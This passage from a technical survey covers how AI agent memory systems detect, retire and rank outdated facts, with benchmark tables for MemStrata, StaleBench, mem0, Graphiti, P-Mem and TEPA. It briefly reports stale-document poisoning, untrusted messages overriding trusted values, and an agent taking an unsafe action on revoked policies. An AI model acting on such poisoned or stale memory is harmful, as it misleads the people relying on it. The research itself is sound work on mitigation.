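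Similarity is still useful for finding candidates, since no unrelated pair scored above 0.62. *MEMOIR* (2026) describes a system for managing agents' memories that uses similarity in this way. The system considers a pair only if its similarity is at least 0.85 and a simple word-based check finds signs of a contradiction. It then prompts a language model with three differently worded versions of the question whether the newer statement replaces the older one, and at least two answers must be yes. With the embedding model that Yadav used, however, the average contradiction would score below 0.85 and would not reach the language model.

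### MemStrata's rule

MemStrata, the memory system that Yadav developed, breaks each statement into parts and compares those:

1. **Extract the parts.** A language model turns the statement into a subject, a relation and a value. For record 2, these might be "the number of reviewers who must approve a deploy", "is" and "two". The prompt forbids the model to put the value in the subject, because the old and new statements would then have different subjects.
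2. **Look for a match.** The software standardizes the spelling of the subject and relation and looks for an active record with the same two parts.
3. **Compare the values.** If there is no matching record, the fact is new. If the values are the same, the statement is a repetition, and if they differ, it is a replacement.
4. **Close the old record.** The software enters an end date for the old record, links it to the new one and keeps it as history. Ordinary retrieval no longer returns it.

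A statement without a single changeable value, such as a general preference, goes to a fallback that combines similarity with a language model's judgment.

Yadav stresses that the rule involves no similarity threshold and no call to a language model. That is true of the comparison, but the extraction uses a language model, and the rule works only if this model describes the subject the same way each time. If it extracts "deploy approvals" from one message and "required reviewers" from another, the store keeps both records active.

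### When a fact held and when the store learned it

*A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes a database that keeps two time periods for each record. Valid time is the period in which the fact was true. Recording time, which the paper calls transaction time, is the period in which the database held that version of the fact.

Suppose the team adopted the two-reviewer rule on September 16 but an engineer didn't tell the assistant about it until September 20. The rule's valid time shows that a deploy on September 18 needed two approvals. If the assistant let that deploy through with one, the rule's recording time explains why, since the store didn't yet contain it.

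In the paper's database, an update ends the recording time of the old version and creates a new one, without physically removing anything. The application supplies the valid time, which is usually the date of the conversation. Here that would be September 20, four days too late, so the database would return the wrong rule for September 18.

*TOKI* (2026), a paper about resolving contradictions in agent memory, uses valid time to define a contradiction. Each fact has a subject *s*, a relation *p*, a value *o* and a period *V* in which it holds. Two facts contradict each other when

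*s*₁ = *s*₂, *p*₁ = *p*₂, *o*₁ ≠ *o*₂ and *V*₁ ∩ *V*₂ ≠ ∅

The last condition means that the periods overlap, so "one reviewer until September 16" is compatible with "two reviewers from September 16". Two different numbers for the same day conflict.

The paper's example shows a weakness in the definition. A store lists penicillin as Alice's medication from March, and in April another writer enters amoxicillin. TOKI treats this as a contradiction, makes one value current and moves the other to an audit record. But a patient can take two drugs at once, so software also needs information about which relations allow only one value at a time.

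### MemStrata on changing and unchanging facts

Yadav tested MemStrata on four sets of invented changes to software projects. Each change was written as two sentences that differed only in the value, and the question was which value was current. Two other sets contained facts that never changed. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small language model, wrote the answers.

| Correct answers (%) | Questions | Embedding search | MemStrata | Earlier version that merged records |
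|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed functions and similar changes | 30 | 43 | 100 | 80 |
| Changed settings | 20 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| New software versions | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Changed interfaces | 20 | 40 | 95 | 95 |
| Unchanging project facts | 50 | 86 | 82 | 62 |
| Long conversation | 30 | 30 | 30 | 13 |

Embedding search scored low on changing facts largely because the reader received both versions and often declined to choose. When Yadav required an answer, embedding search got between 63% and 85% right and gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases. MemStrata gave the outdated value in 3% of cases on one set and never on the others. Most of the gain comes from the rule. With the rule switched off and the rest of the system unchanged, average accuracy on changing facts fell from 99% to 33%.

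The earlier version merged similar records as it stored them, and it gave the reader the extracted parts instead of the original sentence. Yadav attributes its poor results on unchanging facts to detail lost in merging. That is plausible for the long conversation, where merging reduced 100 records to 28. But on the project facts, the store still had 46 records instead of 50, and the reader answered ten more questions wrongly. The terse wording of the extracted parts probably caused some of these errors.

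These results come from tests by an author who sells the system, using one small model and small sets of template sentences. Extraction was also unusually easy. In a further test, the changed value appeared in free prose, and the extractor produced matching parts for only about 44% of the cases. MemStrata then scored 62%, compared with 74% for a search whose results were reordered by a language model. Yadav reports this test in an appendix and excludes it from the main results, arguing that it measures extraction and not the rule, but a deployed memory needs both to work.

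In *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026), Yadav applied the same rule to real code changes from GitHub. Of 707 bug fixes, only 130 (18%) changed a single identifiable value and yielded matching parts for the old and new versions. On these, MemStrata answered 91% of questions correctly, compared with 57% and 59% for the two search methods. Yadav kept only the cases where extraction had succeeded, so the score is weak evidence of how MemStrata would perform on the other 82% of fixes.

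The GitHub data also revealed a bug in how the software compared values. It ignored capital letters and punctuation, so when a path changed from "/API" to "/api", it counted the new value as a repetition and kept the old one. Standardizing text helps match subjects, but it can hide a real change in a value.

### Matching names that vary

People rarely refer to something in the same words every time. Murshed's benchmark, StaleBench, measures how much this matters. It has 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a politician's office or an athlete's team, with dates from the public database Wikidata. Murshed used 424 of them to tune each method and the other 468 to test it. The statements enter the store in chronological order, and each question then asks for the current value without mentioning any value.

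In the easy version, every statement contains the subject's full name. In the hard version, only the first statement does, and later ones use a short form where one exists, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard or "Los Angeles" for the Los Angeles Rams. The questions always use the full name. The table gives the share of questions for which the top-ranked record has the current value.

| How the software matches statements about the same fact | Full names (%) | Short forms (%) |
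|---|---|---|
| No matching, plain embedding search | 46.4 | 11.1 |
| Exact name | 97.2 | 16.9 |
| Similarity above a threshold | 85.9 | 51.3 |
| A language model's judgment | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| Similar spelling, for records only | 96.8 | 71.4 |
| Similar spelling, for records and questions | 98.9 | 83.1 |
| List of short forms, for records only | 97.2 | 77.6 |
| List of short forms, for records and questions | 99.4 | 91.2 |
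| Perfect matching of records | 97.9 | 82.7 |

Exact matching looks almost perfect until the names vary, when it treats most later statements as new facts and leaves 89.3% of the facts spread over several records. A benchmark that repeats full names, as many template-based tests do, would not reveal this problem.

The spelling method compares sets of three-character sequences. If *A* and *B* are the sets for two names, their similarity is

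*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

"Ebrard" has four three-character sequences, and all four are among the 12 in "Marcelo Ebrard", so the similarity is 4/12, or about 0.33. The software links each name it finds to the most similar entry in a list of known subjects, if the score is high enough.

Even perfect matching of records scores only 82.7% when records use short forms of names. The store keeps the right record, but that record may refer to the subject only as "Ebrard", and an embedding search for "Marcelo Ebrard" can miss it. Applying the spelling method to the question as well solves this problem. The software identifies the question's subject, goes directly to that subject's records and takes the newest. This raises the score from 71.4% to 83.1% without extra information or model calls.

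The language model did badly because it matched too few new statements to existing records. For each new statement, Murshed showed GLM-4.6 the four most similar records and asked which, if any, described the same fact. The right record was among the four 86% of the time with short forms, but the model often did not match the statement to it and left 52% of the facts spread over several records. Unlike the spelling method, the model had no list of subjects, and Murshed tried only one prompt. Newer models might do considerably better.

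The best results depend on a good list of names. The spelling method's list originally contained exactly the subjects in the test questions, and the version that matches questions as well as records did as well as perfect matching. When Murshed enlarged the list to 2,995 names, that version fell 19.7 points behind perfect matching. Real nicknames are harder still, because some share no three-character sequence with the full name, as with the motorcycle racer Valentino Rossi and "VR46". In a test that used real nicknames where they existed, the spelling method scored 67.9% when applied to both records and questions, while a complete list of nicknames scored 95.9%.

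StaleBench is also easier than a real store because its 468 test facts have 467 different subjects, so identifying the subject nearly always identifies the fact. The deployment assistant may hold dozens of records about one service, including its port, its owner and its maintenance window. It has to match the attribute as well as the name, which StaleBench hardly tests.

A store can also identify a subject by a language model's internal representation of it instead of by its spelling. *TASK Memory* (Zhao and Wu, 2026) matches memories this way, which raised accuracy on revised facts by 48.7 to 54.7 points. The method works only if the software can read and modify the model's internal activity.

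### How four memory systems fared

Murshed also ran three existing products and a reimplementation of ERASE, a published method, on 150 of the StaleBench facts. Qwen2.5-14B made the memory decisions except where the table lists another model. The scores depend on the content of the top-ranked memory.

| System | Full names (%) | Short forms (%) | What happened to old values |
|---|---|---|---|
| mem0, version 2.0.11 | 48.0 | 15.3 | Stayed beside the new ones |
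| mem0, version 0.1.118 | 57.3 | 20.7 | Often survived an "update" |
| Graphiti, default search | 34.7 | 18.0 | Received a mark that the search ignored |
| Graphiti, valid records first | 83.3 | 64.0 | Ranked below the new ones |
| LangMem | 77.3 | 41.3 | Changed in place, with extra records added |
| ERASE | 86.0 | 70.7 | Changed or deleted, sometimes with unrelated facts |
| ERASE with GLM-4.6 | 95.3 | 71.3 | Changed or deleted, with few wrong deletions |
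| Plain embedding search | 46.0 | 14.0 | Stayed beside the new ones |
| Similar spelling, for records and questions | 100.0 | 92.0 | Replaced |

The two versions of mem0 handle new memories differently, although the documented way of adding one is the same. In the older version, a language model decides whether to add, update or delete a memory. The newer version only adds, and it turned 329 statements into 857 memories. The older version's updates were also unreliable, because they often attached a new statement's label to a memory that still had the old text. It scored 91.3% when judged by the labels but only 57.3% when judged by the text.

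Graphiti marked the old value as invalid in 157 of the 179 replacements in the data. Its default search did not use these marks, as Shen and colleagues also found in their study of revoked policies. Ranking the same results using the marks more than doubled the score, so the problem was in retrieval, not in recognising the change.

With the larger GLM-4.6, LangMem instead combined separate statements into career histories, and 72% of the top-ranked memories named both the current value and an old one. A quarter of them also mentioned a year after 2020, when the data end. The model had added facts from its own training to the store, and no statement in the source log supported them.

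When a new statement arrives, ERASE retrieves the five most similar records and asks a language model to keep, rewrite or delete each one. Qwen2.5-14B sometimes deleted records about people whom the new statement didn't mention, and for 13.3% of the facts no version remained in the search results. With GLM-4.6, a stronger model, that share was 1.3%, but it still couldn't correct an outdated record when a short name kept that record out of the five retrieved.

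A simple spelling comparison beat all four systems, but only it was given a list of the relevant names. The test also covers just 150 facts and two models that are no longer among the best. The test's most useful finding is that each system failed at a different point.

### What overwriting, marking and keeping both lose

Once the software has matched two records, it can overwrite the old one, mark it as replaced, or leave both active. Overwriting erases the history of the fact and makes every wrong match permanent. When Murshed used a similarity threshold on statements with full names, 482 of the 995 statements overwrote a record. In 73 cases the record was about a different fact, and 26 facts disappeared from the store entirely.

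Marking avoids both losses but uses more space. With accurate matching, it was as accurate as overwriting in Murshed's tests but kept 995 records instead of 467. With the similarity threshold, it did slightly worse (82.1% compared with 85.9%), because a wrongly marked record ranks below the one that supposedly replaced it. The record still exists, though, so someone can correct the mistake.

Leaving both records active loses nothing from the store, but it leads to contamination, which greatly reduced the reader's accuracy in some of Murshed's tests. Spencer found that answers were correct more often when the new record mentioned the old value in its own text (79 of 81) than when the old value was a separate dated record (72 of 81). Searches brought the separate records back into the prompt.

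Facts that can have several valid values at once cause problems for both overwriting and marking. Murshed examined 2,436 such facts in a larger set from the same source. Keeping one record per fact, even with perfect matching, put 87.1% of the current values among the top five results. A search that kept every record and favored recent ones found 93.7%. The difference consists of values that were still current but had been replaced by newer ones.

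Some designs therefore decide by category whether new information replaces old information or adds to it. In the commercial memory service documented in Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works*, a new fact or instruction replaces an older one with the same topic, while events such as deployments accumulate. *Fortunate Recall* (2026), a paper about managing memories over time, makes a similar distinction. Under its rules, "User moved to London" replaces "User lives in Istanbul", but "User is thinking about moving to London" is kept alongside it.

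However, categories can be too broad. *Fortunate Recall* files "likes pizza" and "likes sushi" under the same food preference and lets the later statement replace the earlier one, although most people who like sushi also like pizza. *All-Mem* (2026), which tested a memory system that reorganizes itself, lists mistaking an additional detail for a replacement among the most common harmful edits. Whether a new record should replace an old one can also depend on how someone phrases the fact. If a user says they have tried three Korean restaurants and later says four, the new count replaces the old one, but a record of the fourth visit wouldn't replace the records of the first three.

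Every method depends on identifying the newer version. Software that goes by order of arrival makes mistakes when old information arrives late. Suppose that in November the deployment assistant imports a wiki page written in April, when one reviewer was enough. The page arrived last, so it would replace the September rule. When Murshed delivered the last two versions of a quarter of the facts in the wrong order, exact-name matching with overwriting fell from 97.2% to 72.9%. Overwriting only when the new statement had a later date kept the score at 97.2%, but that method fell to 48.8% when the dates were scrambled.

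### Restoring a value after a mistaken update

An update can be a mistake. *Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a client whose budget is $30,000. A message raises it to $50,000, and a week later the agent's user withdraws the new figure as an error. A store that overwrote the $30,000 can't restore it. A store that kept both figures in an unordered list still has the $30,000, but no record that $50,000 replaced it.

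The P-Mem system keeps one current value for each fact and links it to the value it replaced. A language model chooses an operation for each new statement. The main operations would apply to the reviewer rule as follows.

| Operation | Statement that might trigger it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | "We now want two reviewers" | Two is current, and one becomes a past value |
| Reject | "One was never right, it has always been two" | Two is current, and the store marks one as wrong |
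| Contest | "The wiki says two, but I'm not sure" | One stays current but is flagged as disputed |
| Resolve | "I checked, and it is two" | Two is current, and the dispute ends |
| Revoke | "Ignore what I said about two reviewers" | One becomes current again |

To revoke a value, the software follows the link to the previous value and reactivates it. Several corrections in a row move the software back one value at a time.

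Qin and Lu tested this in 140 cases about the location of household objects. Each case stated a location, replaced it with a wrong one and later withdrew the wrong one without repeating the original. P-Mem restored the original every time. A version that deleted old values could not, because the original appeared nowhere else. Searching the unedited statements led to the right answer in 97.9% of cases when the correction came immediately and 92.0% when 32 other events came in between. Marking old records as invalid is not enough to make mistakes reversible. Graphiti kept the original location in every case but never restored it, because it has no operation that makes an invalid record valid again.

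P-Mem also has to recognize when two descriptions refer to the same fact. It compares the embeddings of the attribute names, such as "5K personal best" and "best time over 5 km". If their similarity is at least 0.72, a language model classifies the two names as "same" or "different". Qin and Lu deliberately left the values out of this check. The model accepted 37 of 133 candidate pairs when given only the names, but 2 of 135 when also given the values.

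This matching worked much worse on ordinary conversations. Qin and Lu tested it on 78 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the reader throughout.

| Method | Correct answers (%) | Outdated answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Search the original messages | 69.2 | 24.1 |
| Search them and drop replaced messages | 65.4 | 9.3 |
| Update stored facts as messages arrive | 52.6 | 33.3 |
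| The same, with a 35-billion-parameter extractor | 61.5 | 20.4 |
| The same, with looser matching of names | 57.7 | 13.0 |

(The percentages of outdated answers cover the 54 questions for which the researchers could identify an old value.)

Updating facts on arrival failed partly because people mention changes in passing. One user's figure went from $350,000 to $400,000 in an aside about looking forward to owning a home, and the small model extracted neither number. The larger model extracted both, but it gave most facts a new name each time, so the old values remained as separate records. Looser matching fixed some of these cases but also merged facts that should have stayed separate.

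The method with the fewest outdated answers checks for replaced records later, after a search has found the relevant messages. A language model compares similar messages from different dates and judges whether they give different values for what the question asks about. If they do, the software drops the older one. But when Qin and Lu applied this method to all 500 LongMemEval questions, accuracy on questions that combine several facts, such as how many films someone has watched, fell from 29.3% to 15.2%. The software had treated separate events as successive versions of one fact.

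Recognizing that a record replaces another also doesn't show that the new record can be trusted. MemStrata's rule compares only the content and order of statements, and Qin and Lu acknowledge that in P-Mem an untrusted message can replace a trusted value. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) proposes keeping confirmed facts, claims awaiting verification, and past or rejected records in three separate collections. In the deployment assistant's store, this separation would delay record 2 just as a verified-only rule does.

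P-Mem's contest operation would suit this case better. It would keep record 1 in force, with a visible flag and a link to record 2 as the alternative, until an engineer resolved the dispute. A verified-only filter would still withhold record 2, but the software could show the reader that the rule was in dispute, and the assistant could ask someone before approving the deploy.

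## What happens when old and new versions are retrieved together

Without a verified-only rule, the deployment assistant could receive both reviewer records, so the prompt would contain the right answer. But experiments from 2026 show that a model given both versions often answers with the old value, and that the result depends heavily on whether the prompt indicates which version is newer.

### More text, fewer correct answers

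Poikarayil and colleagues used a history of 455 short statements, numbered from oldest to newest. Of their 100 questions, 74 concern a fact with an old and a new version in the history, and 26 concern a fact with only one version. They retrieved statements by keyword search, gave Qwen2.5-7B between 64 and 512 tokens of them, and counted its correct answers.

| Retrieved text (tokens) | Average number of statements | All questions (%) | Questions with an old version (%) | Other questions (%) |
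|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 45 | 25.7 | 100 |
| 128 | 9 | 40 | 20.3 | 96.2 |
| 256 | 17 | 36 | 16.2 | 92.3 |
| 512 | 34 | 32 | 12.2 | 88.5 |

Even at 64 tokens, the search found both the newest statement and the old version every time. A larger budget therefore could not add anything useful, and the decline in accuracy can't come from old versions appearing only at larger budgets. The extra statements seem to have made an already difficult choice harder. In a longer history of 2,310 statements, accuracy fell from 69% to 58% between the smallest and largest budgets.

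To measure the effect of the old version itself, the researchers kept the amount of text constant. For each of the 74 questions, they first gave the model the newest statement and three unrelated ones, then replaced one unrelated statement with the old version. The prompt included the rule that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones about the same fact. Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly before the swap and 44.6% after it. Qwen3-14B, a newer and larger model, went from 100% to 87.8%. All 50 answers that became wrong after the swap were scored as giving the old value.

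This experiment probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary memories. The newer statements are deliberately false, for example that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the older ones usually match what the model learned in training. To give the newer answer, the model had to contradict its training as well as the older statement. Training gives it no competing answer for an ordinary memory such as how many people must approve a deploy.

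An earlier prompt encouraged Qwen2.5-7B to reply "unknown" when unsure, but retrieving the old version along with the new one hardly changed how often it did so. It replied "unknown" to 38 of the 74 questions with the old version present and to 34 without it, while correct answers fell from 39 to 9 and outdated ones rose from none to 27. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), which tested 39 models on lists of changing values, likewise reports that over 97% of wrong answers came with no sign of uncertainty.

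### Measuring contamination

Murshed turns contamination into a score. Let *R* be the top *k* retrieved records, *C* the current versions of the fact in question and *S* its stale versions. Then

contamination@*k* = 1 if *R* ∩ *C* ≠ ∅ and *R* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅, and 0 otherwise

Averaged over all questions, the score is the share for which the reader receives both versions. A store can reach zero by losing the answer, so a low score is not always good. A verified-only filter does this for the reviewer question, where it lets through only record 1, which is outdated.

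For this reason Murshed always reports contamination alongside recall, which here is the share of questions for which a current version is among the top five records. In the test where later statements use short forms of names, plain embedding search had 88.2% contamination and 89.1% recall. Matching names with a list of short forms cut contamination to 2.4% but also lowered recall to 86.5%, so a small part of the apparent improvement came from failing to retrieve a current version.

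### The same first record, but different answers

Comparing two of Murshed's methods shows the effect of the lower-ranked records. Both look up records by the question's subject and put the newest first, but one keeps every version of a fact and the other keeps only the latest. They return the same first record for all 468 questions and differ only in the other four records. The table compares them with plain embedding search and with a simple fix that puts the newer of the top two results first.

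| Method | Current version ranked first (%) | Contamination of the top five (%) | Qwen2.5-14B correct (%) | GLM-4.6 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 46.4 | 97.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 |
| Embedding search, sorted by date | 92.5 | 97.4 | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| Subject lookup, every version kept | 98.9 | 99.8 | 32.7 | 68.4 |
| Subject lookup, latest version only | 98.9 | 0 | 98.3 | 97.9 |

One reader scored 65.6 points lower when the old versions were kept, and the other scored 29.5 points lower. Yet the two methods would score the same on a test that checks only the first retrieved result. The method that keeps everything would even score higher on a test of whether the top five results include the current value, because it never loses a version.

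Sorting by date is similarly misleading. It changed only the order of the five records that reached the reader. The first result improved by about 46 points, but final-answer accuracy fell by 22.9 points with Qwen2.5-14B and rose by only 6.6 with GLM-4.6.

These readers had a harder task than Poikarayil and colleagues' readers in one respect. The prompt contained no dates or numbers, so they had no reliable way to tell which team an athlete had joined last, apart from what they already knew. (With no records, they answered 8.8% and 24.4% of the questions correctly.) The low scores therefore reflect missing information as much as poor reasoning. The test is still realistic, because many memory systems pass on only the text of each record.

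Removing old versions also makes room for statements about other subjects, so contamination is not the only difference between the two methods. Murshed therefore also built prompts by hand that contained only the relevant statements.

| Statements in the prompt | Qwen2.5-14B correct (%) | GLM-4.6 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| Old version, then current version | 85.0 | 63.7 |
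| Current version, then old version | 31.4 | 59.2 |
| Old version only | 0 | 0 |

### The order of the records

Qwen2.5-14B tended to repeat whichever value came last. Software usually lists the best match first, which puts it furthest from a question at the end of the prompt, so sorting by date moved the right record to the worst position for this model. When Murshed reversed the list, accuracy with date sorting rose from 32.9% to 70.3%. With plain embedding search, reversing the list barely changed overall accuracy. It did change 213 of the 468 answers, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. When the store held only the latest version, reversing the list changed no answers.

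The order affected GLM-4.6 much less, and the 4.5-point difference could be due to chance. The model still lost about 35 points or more whenever an old version was present. Some of its errors were less harmful, because it named both values instead of giving only the wrong one. A team can easily try putting the newest record last, but the benefit depends on the model.

Even explicitly labeling a value as obsolete may not cancel the effect of its position in the prompt. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested prompts that identified one value as obsolete and asked for the latest update. Qwen2.5-7B gave the obsolete value in 14.8% of 600 prompts when its mentions were far from the question and 36.7% when they were near.

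A fact that changes often can leave many old versions behind. *Unable to Forget* (2025) gave models a stream of values for 46 items, with between 3 and 400 updates per item, and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of points. At 400 updates, all but one of the mid-sized models scored zero, while larger models stayed relatively accurate. A memory search would rarely return 400 versions of one fact, but the result is a reason not to send an agent's whole history to a small model.

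### Adding a date to each record

Murshed repeated the reader tests with the year printed next to each statement. The gap between keeping every version and keeping only the latest disappeared for Qwen2.5-14B, which scored 98.3% with both, and shrank to 1.5 points for GLM-4.6, which scored 95.7% with every version and 97.2% with the latest. Even plain embedding search reached about 96% with either reader. A date adds only a few tokens and requires no deletion, which is a strong reason to try dates before building software that recognizes and retires old records. Dates would also have helped in the study of revoked policies, where an instruction to ignore superseded facts did little because the agents saw no dates.

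The remedy isn't always available:

- **The memory system may not return the date.** Neither version of mem0 that Murshed tested returns the date from which a fact holds. It returns only when the store created or last changed the record.
- **The dates may be wrong.** When Murshed scrambled them, date sorting put the current version first for only 48.4% of questions, down from 92.5%. A reader that relies on printed dates would presumably be misled too, though this was not part of the reader tests.
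- **The store may be too small.** Keeping every version takes about twice as many records as keeping only the latest. In a simulation with 12 changing facts and room for 12 records, a store that discarded its oldest records and sorted the rest by date put the right version first 47% of the time. A store with one record per fact always did.

Dates also helped little in *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark about Vietnam's 2025 reform of its provinces and wards. When seven small models received a passage from before the reform and one from after it, between 14% and 30% of their answers were outdated. Stating the date of each passage recovered at most 4 points. The difference from Murshed's result may lie in the models, or in the texts, because a year is easier to use beside a one-line statement than beside an encyclopedia passage with many other details.

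In *ViAdminShift*, the share of outdated answers from the small models rose to between 32% and 62% when the old information was a plain template sentence and the new information was an excerpt from Wikipedia. Agent memories can easily have the same difference in form. An agent may retrieve a tidy record such as "One reviewer must approve a deploy" together with a September message that mentions the new rule in passing.

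### Do stronger models solve the problem?

Stronger models make far fewer of these mistakes when the prompt makes clear which version is newer. Qwen3-14B made 9 errors after the swap, while Qwen2.5-7B made 41. In *When Context Changes*, GPT-4o never gave the obsolete value in either set of 600 prompts, and its accuracy was 98.3% with that value far from the question and 96.5% with it nearby. Five other models in *ViAdminShift* gave outdated answers 0% to 5% of the time when the two passages had the same form, but for two of them the rate rose to 10% and 16% with the mixed forms. All five also knew about the reform from their training, an advantage no model has with a team's private rules.

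A strong model can't recover a correction that it never receives. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) tested models on facts that had changed, such as medical advice, and gave them a single outdated document. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without the document, but got 74 of those wrong with it. The paper found no systematic benefit from model size. The reviewer question under a verified-only rule is similar, because the reader receives only the old record. Unlike GPT-5.5, though, the assistant didn't learn the right answer in training.

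The same limit applies when both versions are retrieved without dates, and better reasoning doesn't supply the missing dates. In the study of revoked policies, GPT-5.5 still took the unsafe action in a third of the trials.

Several combinations remain untested. Poikarayil and colleagues used two models from one family, keyword search and at most one old version per fact. None of the experiments with both versions and clear dates used the strongest models of late 2026. Those models may make few errors on short lists of explicit statements, but they could perform quite differently with dozens of retrieved records, several old versions or changes that no record states outright.

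### Let the model find candidates and code choose

The reader normally has to do several things in one step: find the statements that concern the question, ignore the others, set aside what it learned in training, choose the newest value and write the answer. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, split this work in two. A language model first lists every retrieved statement that answers the question, with its number and value, and is told not to pick a winner. Ordinary code then takes the candidate with the highest number. If *K* is the list and each candidate *c* has a number *s*(*c*), the answer is the value of

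*c*\* = arg max over *c* in *K* of *s*(*c*)

For the reviewer question, the list would contain "one, March" and "two, September", and the code would return "two". The code could also read each record's status and report that the newest value is unverified, leaving the assistant to ask someone. A verified-only filter would have removed that value before the comparison.

They tested this on the same benchmark as Poikarayil and colleagues, with GPT-4o-mini, ten retrieved statements and 100 questions at each of four history lengths.

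| Correct answers (%) | 6,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 262,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 63 | 70 | 75 | 61 | 67.2 |
| Model lists candidates, then a model chooses | 70 | 75 | 77 | 82 | 76.0 |
| Model lists candidates, then code chooses | 71 | 78 | 81 | 82 | 78.0 |

The full method gained 10.8 points on average and 21 on the longest history. Most of the gain came from making the list. Replacing the second model call with code added only 2 points on average and nothing on the longest history, so even this small model could usually pick the highest number once it had a clean list. Code still takes less compute, gives the same result every time and is easier to test. The comparison with direct answers doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because the prompt, the output format and the randomness setting also changed.

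In a spot check of about 30 errors, roughly half involved a candidate about the wrong subject or attribute. The problem of matching records therefore remains, but the method moves it from when records are stored to when a question is asked.

The gain also failed to carry over to a benchmark of chat histories. On 45 LongMemEval questions about changed facts, with the dates of chat sessions in place of numbers, the method answered 26 correctly and direct answering 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The five questions that only direct answering got right show why "take the newest" is too narrow a rule. Three needed a yes or no, one asked for the previous state, and one required combining events over a period. The method would also fail on the assistant's question about how the reviewer rule has changed, because the code would discard the old value that the answer needs.

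### When memory is worse than no memory

Old records can leave an agent worse off than having no memory at all. *TEPA* shows this with a simulated agent that chooses a tool for each task and remembers which tool worked for which kind of task. Partway through, a hidden change makes a different tool the right one. Over 50 runs, an agent that kept every lesson active succeeded in 21.0% of tasks after the change, compared with 30.9% for an agent without memory and 95.0% for one using TEPA's method.

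The method stores each lesson under a key (the kind of task) with a value (the tool that worked), and counts the later results that support it, *s*, and contradict it, *f*. From these it estimates how likely the lesson is to be right:

*q* = (*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2)

The system revokes a lesson if *q* falls below 0.3 after at least five results. This rule alone would be slow, because a lesson with ten successes would need 25 failures to bring *q* to 11/37, just below 0.3. The system therefore also revokes a lesson once the lesson has at least three recent results, if fewer than 34% of them are successes. Revoked lessons stay in an archive, and a new lesson needs three supporting results before the system considers it. Most of the remaining errors came in the first few tasks after the change, before enough contradicting results had accumulated.

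An agent that replaced each lesson with the latest successful one also scored 21.0%. It kept trying the old tool and never succeeded with the new one, so it had no new lesson to replace the old one. In this test, a store that keeps an old value until a new one is confirmed can keep it indefinitely.

The agent in these tests was a fixed program that followed whatever its memory returned, so the scores don't predict how a language model would behave. The paper's mathematical argument is more general. If retrieval exposes an old version in a share *p* of cases and the reader then follows it with probability *η*, the old versions add at least

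*p* × *η*

to the error rate. Memory becomes worse than none when this exceeds the benefit of the current records it supplies. Suppose that 90% of lookups for changed facts are contaminated. A reader that follows the old value 55% of the time, as Qwen2.5-7B did after the swap, would lose about 50 points. At Qwen3-14B's rate of 12%, the loss would be 11 points.

Revocation prevents harm but doesn't guarantee that memory is useful. In a test with changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tries out each lesson before adopting it scored 91.0% overall, statistically indistinguishable from the score with no memory. The method also depends on recognizing which results belong together. Deliberately corrupting 20% of the keys lowered success after the reversal from 95.0% to 77.7%.

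On the longest history in the benchmark that Reddy and Challaram used, TEPA answered no questions correctly, while a store that kept everything answered 35% correctly. A version of TEPA that never revoked anything also scored zero, so revocation was not the cause. The paper attributes the failure to the difficulty of selecting text from very long histories, but the store that kept everything used the same search. Some other part of TEPA, perhaps the way it creates or promotes lessons, must have lost records needed to answer the questions.

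## Limiting retrieval by owner, purpose and time

Even if the billing team verified record 5, its port would still be the wrong answer to a question about "our service". A verified-only filter would let the record through, and rechecking it wouldn't help, because the record is correct about the service it describes.

Scoped retrieval considers only records meant for the person, project, team or purpose behind a request, so the same record can be eligible for one request and ineligible for the next. Verification instead compares a record with evidence, and its result is the same whoever asks.

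### One record, two questions

Eligibility also depends on the time a question is about. Record 1, the old reviewer rule, is ineligible for a question about the present but eligible for one about how the rule has changed.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, call a record admissible if the reader may use it for the request at hand, given who is asking, the policy in force and the time in question. In one of their examples from two public benchmarks, a user asks which Lisbon travel date to put in an out-of-office reply. The store has both "Departure is March 7" and a later message that the original flight on March 14 is going ahead, so the March 7 record is inadmissible. Another user asks how the timing of a medicine has changed, and the answer requires every earlier schedule. A third has told the assistant to forget some details about a phone's battery,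 so those details are inadmissible even though they are correct.

The rule has three tests: owner (*n*), policy (*g*) and time (*ℓ*). Each test returns 1 for a pass, 0 for a known violation and "?" if the information is missing. The combined result *a* is

- 0 if any of *n*, *g* and *ℓ* is 0
- 1 if all three are 1
- ? in every other case

The rule therefore excludes a record with any known violation, even if other information about it is missing. If there is no known violation but some information is missing, the case remains unresolved. The examples below show how the rule would treat some of the deployment assistant's records, with a few invented labels.

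| Record and question | Owner | Policy | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1, "How many reviewers does a deploy need now?" | 1 | 1 | 0 | Excluded |
| Record 1, "How has the reviewer rule changed?" | 1 | 1 | 1 | Admissible |
| Record 4, "When is the maintenance window?", no policy label | 1 | ? | 1 | Unresolved |
| Record 5, "Which port does our service use?", no policy label | 0 | ? | 1 | Excluded |

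The software still needs a way to handle missing labels. In the experiments, the owner filter removed records without an owner label, while the policy and time filters removed only records with a known violation.

### Comparing methods at equal recall

A search can have a low rate of violations, like a low contamination score, just because it returned very little. For example, a question might need five records. One method returns two admissible records, only one of which is needed. Another returns eight, including four of the five needed and one that is inadmissible because it belongs to another team. The first method looks better if only violations are counted, although it found just one of the five needed records.

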